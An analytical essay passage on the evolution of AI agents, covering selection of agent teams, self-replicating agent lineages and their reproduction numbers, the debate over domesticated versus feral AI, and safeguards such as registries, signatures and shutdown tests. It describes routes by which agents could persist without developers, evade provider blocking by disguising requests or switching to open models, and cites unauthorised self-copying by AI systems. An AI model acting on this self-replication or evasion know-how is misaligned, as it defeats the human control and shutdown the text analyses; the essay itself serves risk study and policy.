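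Counting teams can also give a different answer from counting agents. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, discusses an example in which one group produces four daughter groups of three and another produces three daughter groups of four. Both leave twelve individuals, but the first leaves more groups. Gardner makes the two counts agree by weighting every descendant by its expected long-term contribution to future generations.

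### What biologists require of a new individual

The ancestors of animals were single cells that reproduced separately. When such individuals come to form a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, biologists call the change a transition in individuality. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives honeybee colonies as another example. Colonies differ from one another, they produce new colonies, and the new ones resemble the old because each descends from a single queen.

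A team of agents would therefore need to reproduce as a team, and its copies would need to resemble it more than they resemble other teams. The donor-game experiments by Vallinder and Hughes met neither requirement. Separate groups running on the same model reached different levels of cooperation, but nobody founded new groups from the cooperative ones. Pooling experience, as in *Group-Evolving Agents*, isn't enough for selection to act on whole groups unless the program also copies some groups more often than others.

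Rainey explains that the main problem depends on what the group is made of. It is how the group reproduces when the members are nearly identical, since inheritance is then easy, but it is inheritance when the members differ and can multiply separately. A group of ten copies of one assistant could restart from any one copy, whereas a team with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer has to pass on all three in a working combination.

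Competition inside the group also has to be limited. Gardner shows that we should expect groups to look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them, either because the members are clones or because something represses competition between them. A group can therefore be a unit of selection without being what he calls a unit of adaptation. In the example with two teams, selection between teams favours the one that shares more, but selection within that team keeps reducing the sharing that makes it successful. Running every agent on the same frozen model doesn't make them clones in this sense, because they can still inherit different prompts.

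*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* describes how selecting whole groups gives their members a shared fate. If an agent can be copied only when its whole team is copied, it gains nothing from outdoing its teammates.

### How outside structures can supply these conditions

The origin of group reproduction looks circular. Group reproduction is complicated enough that we would expect it to have evolved through selection among groups, but that selection requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey proposes that the environment can at first cause groups to reproduce, a process he calls ecological scaffolding.

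He imagines bacteria in a pond with little oxygen below the surface. They grow better at the top, but they need reeds to hold on to. One cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and dies. A cell from another mat can then settle on the vacant reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, and each new mat resembles its parent because it starts from one cell. Selection therefore acts on the mats even though the bacteria cannot build or reproduce a larger organism. Cells that grow slowly but make a longer-lasting mat can outcompete faster-growing cells in the long run.

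Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mix and started two new communities from each of the rest, each with about 100 cells. After 35 rounds, they still had yellow communities. When they chose the 30 survivors at random instead, the green strain took over every community because it grew faster.

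The experiment shows that selection on groups can overcome selection inside them, but the researchers did all the copying. Rainey expects continued selection to favour interactions between the strains that restore an even mix. In mathematical models, communities that have evolved such interactions keep resembling their parents after the outside structure is removed.

A company that runs agent teams for hundreds of online shops could supply the same conditions with ordinary software. Each team would have a folder that other teams couldn't read, which would separate the teams as the gaps between reeds separate the mats. Every few months, the company would shut down the teams with the worst results and set up new ones from templates of the best. The templates would contain the best teams' prompts, skills, roles and permissions, including everything those teams had added since they started. Teams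 would vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, although no agent could copy a team.

If the company never copied or deleted individual agents, it would also remove most selection inside teams. Agents could still compete through their edits to shared files, which the next team would inherit.

Copying whole teams also avoids a problem that Gardner raises about groups whose members have different roles. If planners and reviewers multiply at different rates, a single measure of their team's success may be meaningless. When a team is copied from a template, every role is copied the same number of times, so we can treat the team as one unit.

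Developers already use selection on groups elsewhere in machine learning. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes evolutionary algorithms that divide a population into groups, by explicit analogy with group selection in biology.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) extends the argument to whole firms. Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If portable AI systems contained a firm's routines, knowledge and training procedures, someone could copy them to start a similar firm with new staff. Competition might then favour the firms that most reliably produced others like themselves, and employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the systems' routines. Rainey acknowledges that this is speculative. A firm also depends on customers, contracts and reputation, which are harder to copy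 than files.

### Choosing agents by how they perform alone

A company could instead find the agent that performs best alone and fill a team with copies of it. An experiment with much simpler agents suggests that this is risky. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) evolved agents to follow chemical trails and then tested groups of clones. Groups from the later stages of evolution performed worse than earlier ones, although individual performance stayed high.

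These agents were small neural networks, not language models, and evolution changed their weights. *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes networks with 82 weights. The program scored each network by how much simulated scent a single agent collected in a field. Every ten generations, it put 1,024 copies of the best network into one field, where each agent left scent that others could collect. The program measured the group's performance but didn't use that score to choose parents.

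The average amount that agents collected in a group peaked around generation 500, when most agents sat still in clusters. Later the clusters grew and began to move, and the average fell back to roughly its level at generation 100.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. The 2026 paper attributes it to a weaker link between what the agents sensed and how they moved. In the 2024 results, however, this link was weakest around generation 500, when the groups performed best. Across ten evolutionary runs, the correlation between link strength and group performance in later generations averaged −0.41, so weaker links tended to accompany better performance.

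The 2024 version also suggests that the weights may have drifted. Once many networks did equally well alone, selection no longer distinguished between them, and their effect on a group could change by chance. This fits the design well, because the program never rewarded group performance. Selection among different types inside a group can't explain the decline, since the members were identical and none reproduced during the test. A company that tests agents only individually could miss a similar decline in how its teams perform.

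### Whether copied teams are descendants or products

Free movement of skills makes it hard for one network to inherit anything distinctive from another. Suppose 80% of the agents in one team have a skill, compared with 20% in another. In each round, both teams replace a random 30% of their agents with agents from the same public registry. The difference shrinks from 60 percentage points to 42 after one round and to about 10 after five. By then, a team's skills reflect the registry more than the team's ancestry.

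Rainey makes a related argument about human societies. One society can expand and replace another, but ideas spread between them, and societies don't leave offspring that resemble them the way beehives do. He thinks groups of people could become units of selection only under draconian rules, imposed from outside, about who may join a group and who may reproduce with whom. Access permissions are the equivalent of such rules for software agents, so this objection is much weaker for a company's private teams of agents than for an open network.

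A team's organisation can also survive when skills move between teams. Two teams could use the same skills but differ in who checks whose work. If copies of each team kept these arrangements, and the arrangements affected how often the company copied each team, selection could still act on the arrangements.

Another objection is that a template is more like a car design than a parent. A factory can build more of a popular car, but the new cars don't inherit anything from the earlier ones. If the company builds every team from one master template, whatever a running team adds to its own files is lost when that team ends, so an increase in the number of teams would show only that the product was selling well.

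Whether this objection holds depends on what the company copies. Selection can be real even when a person does the copying, as in breeding. If the company saves a running team with its accumulated changes and starts a new team from that copy, the new team has a parent. If engineers keep several master templates, revise them and drop the less successful ones, the templates form lineages and are the units of selection. But if engineers redesign the organisation for each new team, any resemblance to older teams may come from the engineers' habits.

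*Autogenic transitions in individuality* accepts that the boundary between evolution and design would remain blurred for AI systems that reproduce. It also describes "persistence without descent", in which a system keeps accumulating improvements but leaves no offspring. A single agent network that runs for years and improves by revising its files would fit that description.

People sometimes disagree about units of selection because they are asking different questions. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, Martins and Nomura distinguish the entity that succeeds or fails as a whole, the one that transmits the inherited structure, the one that has the adaptations and the one that benefits. In our example, a team might win or lose customers, a template might transmit the team's organisation, and the company might get the profit. Calling the team a unit of selection would then be reasonable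 in the first sense but misleading in the second.

### What data would decide

For a particular company or platform, we would need to know:

- which team each new team came from, and whether the company copied a running team or a master template
- how closely each new team's roles, links and permissions match its parent's, compared with an unrelated team of the same age
- how many copies each team left, and how many each agent inside it left

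The comparison with unrelated teams matters because teams that use the same registry and model may look alike without any inheritance between them. EvoMap's records are far from enough to establish inheritance between teams, since they rarely show the ancestry of even a single solution.

These records still would not show that a team's organisation caused its success, because well-organised teams might also have better prompts. To separate these effects, the company could organise identical sets of agents in different ways, and put different agents into the same organisation. It could then check whether results depended more on the agents or on how they were organised.

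It would also need a comparison set of teams that it copied at random, as in the neutral condition of the market experiment.

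## What would let agents persist and spread without their developers

A company that copies its best teams of agents also pays for their computing and can shut them down. If the company closes, its agents stop once nobody pays the bills, however well they worked. Agents can outlast their developers only if someone else keeps them running or they cover their own costs. New copies must also appear at least as fast as old ones stop.

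### When a lineage replaces itself

Let b be the average number of new copies that one running copy brings about per day, and L the average number of days it runs. The average number of successors per copy is then:

R = b × L

R, the average number of new copies made from each agent over its lifetime, is the same whether an agent or a person starts the copies. At 0.02 copies a day over a 40-day life, R is 0.8 and the lineage dies out. A hundred such agents would leave 80 successors, those would leave 64, and the tenth generation would have about 11. The original hundred would still lead to about 400 further copies in total, so a lineage that is dying out can keep producing new copies for months.

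Even with an R above 1, a lineage can die out by chance while it is small. Take an R of 1.5, and suppose copies appear at random moments over a fixed lifespan, so that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution. A copy then has a 22% chance of leaving no successor at all (e^−1.5). If it does leave some, their lines may fail later. The line from one copy ends only if the lines of all its successors end, so the probability q that it eventually dies out satisfies:

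q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.5, q is about 0.42, so the lineages of five copies started independently would all die out only about 1.3% of the time. Variation in lifespan raises q. If copies have the same average lifespan but face a constant daily risk of shutdown, q rises to 0.67 because many shut down before making any copies.

R doesn't measure how fast a population grows. Copies that run for 4 days and produce 0.375 successors a day have the same R as copies that run for 40 days and produce 0.0375 a day, but the shorter-lived copies multiply ten times as fast, which leaves people a tenth of the time to respond. R tends to fall as a population grows, since copies compete for the same customers and attract more attention from anyone trying to stop them.

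The formula for q treats each copy's fate as independent, which is a poor assumption for agents that all depend on one company's model. If the company blocked them, ten thousand copies could stop on the same day, however high R had been.

### Money, accounts and people

An agent needs a server to run on and a model to call, and somebody has to pay for both. Suppose each agent in a lineage spends $5 a day and earns $8, and the lineage pools the surplus to set up new copies at $100 each. Each agent then pays for 0.03 copies a day. If hosts and model providers shut these agents down after 40 days on average, each agent funds an average of 1.2 copies in its lifetime, so R is 1.2. If daily costs rose to $6, R would fall to 0.8. If costs stayed at $5 but better detection shortened the average life to 30 days, R would fall to 0.9.

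Competition could have the same effect as a price rise. A firm's own agents could do the same work for little more than $5 a day, because they wouldn't have to save money for copies.

Agents depend on accounts as much as on money. Hosting services, model providers and payment companies can each close an account, which stops every copy that relies on it. A lineage with a separate account for every copy is harder to stop, but having to set up each account makes copying more difficult.

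An agent can persist without earning money if people are interested enough to support it. An owner who enjoys an agent may pay its bills for years and recommend its personality files to friends. The lineage then persists without its developers, but only while people stay interested. Moltbook lost most of its active agents, probably in large part because interest faded.

Prompts and skills cost almost nothing to store, much less than agents cost to run. A stored skill does nothing until an agent loads it, but it can stay in a registry after every agent that used it has stopped, then spread again when a new agent fetches it. A lineage of files therefore ends only when the last copy disappears or nobody reads it any more.

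### Personality self-replicators

*Personality self-replicators* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, describes how agents might spread without copying model weights. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others mainly in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that set out its personality and aims. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and the model stays on its provider's servers. With notes and history, the files might reach a megabyte. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, a million times as much, and their developers guard them.

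In the post's harmless example, an owner asks her agent to set up a second copy of itself on a server she rents, and it does. This becomes worrying if nobody supervises the copy, for instance because the owner has stopped paying attention. Once there are many unsupervised copies with edited files, the post expects the ones that spread best to become common. They might be better at planning or raising money, or just more likely to copy themselves. They can spread whether or not their personalities are in any sense genuine.

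According to the post, the likely results are scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing, and a catastrophe is unlikely. Its closest comparison is with computer viruses, which can be very persistent. Police in eight countries took down the servers of the malware network Emotet in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

Cost is an obvious objection. Agents that work unsupervised for weeks have needed advanced models, and they read a lot of text at every step, so they quickly become expensive to run. The post replies that agents can work for much less money than people, and that some attempts to make agents fund themselves have succeeded, though it admits that real successes are hard to tell from hype. But charging less than people may not be enough if an agent also has to compete with agents whose owners pay their bills.

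Another objection is that present agents mostly wait for instructions or ask permission, and developers train commercial models to refuse many harmful tasks. An agent is therefore unlikely to start spreading on its own. This protects less against a person who wants it to spread, because that person can write the aim of making copies into its files, and the copies will inherit that aim. The post mentions one developer who hopes to release such agents.

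Model providers also have a good deal of control, because every copy must keep sending them requests. They can look for patterns typical of such agents and block the agents they find. But these requests are a tiny part of a provider's traffic, and the agents can disguise them or switch to another provider. The agents could also use an open-weight model, which no provider can withdraw from people who already have it. According to the post, from early 2026, only the most sophisticated models could run long-lived agents, but open models were likely to follow. Provider control becomes less reliable as open models improve.

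Switching models can also make an agent less capable, because evolved skills often help other models less than the one they evolved with. The same may be true of a personality file. So a lineage that survives a provider's ban by switching models could still leave fewer copies afterwards.

### Why copying alone is not evolution

Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation, but say this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". An agent that makes 10,000 identical copies of itself increases the size of the population without changing its composition.

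In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) class most computer viruses as at best a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because some spread more than others but they have no source of new variation. Most new variation among agents would have to come from agents that edit their own files or from people who modify the agents.

Whether a failing lineage recovers could depend on how often such edits help. If 100 agents have an R of 0.8, and 1 in 100 new copies has an inheritable change that raises R to 1.5, the chance that at least one improved line escapes early extinction is about 88%, assuming Poisson numbers of successors. If only 1 copy in 10,000 has the change, the chance is about 2%. Nobody seems to have measured how often such changes occur in agents outside a laboratory. *Personality self-replicators* assumes that the files can change freely and still work, which is plausible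 for a description of a personality but less so for the instructions that copying depends on.

### The dispute over breeding and going feral

Researchers have debated since 2023 whether AI systems are close to this kind of evolution and whether it would make them dangerous. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems in a competitive economy would satisfy Lewontin's conditions. He expected advanced AI systems to become selfish and seek dominance, because selection usually favours organisms that look after themselves and altruism evolves only in special circumstances.

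Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold but reject Hendrycks's conclusion, because it depends on blind selection, with nobody choosing. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not anyone does the selecting. Dogs and wolves both meet them, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. A domesticated AI system could still be dangerous under this definition, since an army could breed AI weapons for lethality.

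They also doubt that deception would fix Hendrycks's argument. An AI system that hides its selfishness from its developers must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. For evolution to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

A weaker part of their case is that AI developers borrow so freely from each other that lines of descent mix and natural selection "loses traction". That may be true of whole AI systems, but a skill can keep its own line of descent while passing between unrelated agents, so selection can still act on the skill.

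In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replaced the terms "domesticated" and "feral" with breeder and ecosystem scenarios and gave reasons to worry about both. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which had little to do with whether people could control the animals, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems escape control. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes another of the paper's arguments, that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Harm doesn't require high intelligence either, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any.

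The paper also argues that open-weight models and shared agent templates already resemble wild populations more than bred livestock, because many people copy and change them for different reasons. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later favour agents that attract attention or evade its filters.

Boudry (2026), in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a plan, produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds. They wanted different things, so they selected for different traits, and that kind of divergence makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. He adds that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any person but no harder to control. A condensed version of this reply appeared in July as a commentary in *Proceedings of the National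 Academy of Sciences*, which had also published *Evolvable AI*.

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can act only on a board, while an agent may have access to servers, money and messages. The point about many breeders is stronger, but it leaves out whether anyone can stop the copying, which matters for safety. People may make every decision to copy a skill and still be unable to stop it from spreading. EvoMap's operators were all breeders in Boudry's sense, yet together they produced a registry full of unused solutions. The words "domesticated" and "feral" tend to blur the difference between choosing what to copy and being able to stop the copying.

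Müller and colleagues argue in their rejoinder, also from July, that breeding itself can go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a variant fails catastrophically once in a million tasks. Ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the variant spread and its copies did ten million tasks, we should expect about ten such failures.

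Boudry (2026), in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. This shows that breeders can produce useful animals without understanding inheritance. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because a farmer's mistake affected only one herd at first, while a faulty skill can reach thousands of agents in a day.

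Boudry's main argument in that essay is that present AI systems have no interests that deception could serve. How common a gene becomes depends on its effects, but whether a deployed model deceives someone in a given conversation doesn't affect how widely it is copied. This argument fits frozen weights fairly well but is less convincing for prompts and skills, since a skill with an exaggerated description may get more downloads, and its copies inherit the description.

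The debate about evolutionary AI may be wrong to focus on selfishness. Ramsey and Tao (2026) take that view in their title, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is consistent with this view, since accuracy collapsed even though no agent had a selfish aim.

### Evidence and precaution

Several of these disagreements are empirical. Records of whether people or agents start new copies could show how much of the agents' reproduction people still control. To test whether selecting for ability makes agents harder to control, researchers could measure ability and controllability in successive generations, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with accuracy and token use. They could study evasion in a sealed environment by blocking some variants and tracking which of their descendants get through.

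Other claims are predictions that would be risky to test directly. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but he expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that AI systems could replace or dominate humanity. Examples from biology are limited evidence for either view, because AI systems, unlike parasites, could read about the measures against them and rewrite themselves.

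The case for acting now rests largely on precaution. Müller and colleagues appeal to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further by arguing that, when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That rule is about how much risk to accept, so no measurement could prove or refute it.

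Boudry objects that the precautionary principle leaves out what people lose by forgoing a technology. He cites deaths from air pollution after countries rejected nuclear power. He accepts that a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies people to predict whether AI systems will acquire drives of their own.

The two sides agree on the most specific proposal, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry endorses. Few useful services require an agent to spread without supervision, so the ban would do little harm even if the danger is remote. This makes it much easier to justify than a general restriction on evolving prompts or harnesses.

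### Central control of copying

*Evolvable AI* mainly recommends central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and says this control must be "absolute and complete", according to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Close to complete control may be possible for the weights of a large unreleased model, because few companies have them and the files are huge, but it isn't realistic for a 50-kilobyte set of instructions.

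Controlling running agents is more practical than controlling files. Hosts can look for servers that constantly call models, model providers can refuse requests, and payment companies can demand proof of identity. *Personality self-replicators* recommends preparing all three measures in advance. None of them would stop every agent, so there would be some selection for agents that evade them.

Incomplete controls can still help a lot, because each copy is another chance for a better variant to appear. Applying them while there are few agents matters more than making them perfect. In the earlier example, 100 agents with an R of 0.8 led to about 400 further copies and had an 88% chance of producing an improved line that lasted. If controls reduce R to 0.5, the same agents lead to only about 100 further copies and the chance drops to 44%, even if the improved variant escapes the controls entirely.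 With the same controls and only 10 agents at the start, the chance is about 6%.

### Safeguards when only prompts and skills spread

Rana and Singh want developers and regulators to check a whole agentic system for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances by itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- something produces variation, such as rewriting or merging
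- rewards, benchmarks, popularity or survival favour some variants
- it has access to browsers, cloud computing or other outside systems

The web shop's assistant has every property except the first. It cannot start new agents, but it can edit and publish a skill, which other agents can then fetch. A rule that applied only to self-copying agents would miss agents like this one, even though their skills can evolve. Rana and Singh don't specify how many of the properties should trigger controls or how strong each must be, so their proposal is more a checklist than a measured threshold. For skills, a registry could add an estimate of R, the average number of further installations each installation leads to.

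Their proposed conditions for release work quite differently depending on what spreads:

| Safeguard | Agents that start copies of themselves | Prompts and skills passing between existing agents |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous purchase of cloud computing, no unsupervised deployment | Limits copying directly | Little effect, because the receiving agents are already running |
| Sandboxed execution (running the agent in a closed environment) | Can keep the agent away from other servers | Limits damage, but a skill can still spread if the sandbox allows sharing |
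| Signed and revocable variants | Hosts and providers can refuse unsigned agents | Works for exact copies if agents check signatures |
| Records of ancestry | Show which copies to stop | Show where a faulty instruction went, except for private copies |
| Independent logs of risky actions | Can reveal attempts to deploy a copy | Can reveal harm and, if they cover file sharing, the route a skill took |
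| Shutdown tests | Check that a running agent stops when told to | Don't remove text that other agents have already saved |

Signatures are among the more useful measures for skills, but rewriting weakens them because a paraphrased skill no longer matches its old signature. Agents that load only signed skills would ignore the new version, which stops it from spreading among them but also blocks helpful improvements until someone approves them. Agents that accept unsigned text gain little protection. Revocation works best when people revoke a family of related skills together, which requires the ancestry records Rana and Singh propose.

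A registry also lets its operators limit the spread of a harmful skill by removing it. Suppose each installation of the skill leads to 1.2 more, 0.9 through the registry and 0.3 because agents send the file directly to each other. Removing the skill from the registry cuts R from 1.2 to 0.3. The skill then dies out after about 43 more installations for every 100 that already exist, provided direct sharing doesn't increase. Removal would do much less if agents mostly shared files directly.

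*Evolvable AI* also proposes changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. This suits skills well because registries already decide what to rank and reward. Registries could check for real use by independent users, as EvoMap would need to do, and limit new versions to a small group of agents at first. Correlated traits would remain a risk, since selecting for few reported failures may also select for skills that hide errors.
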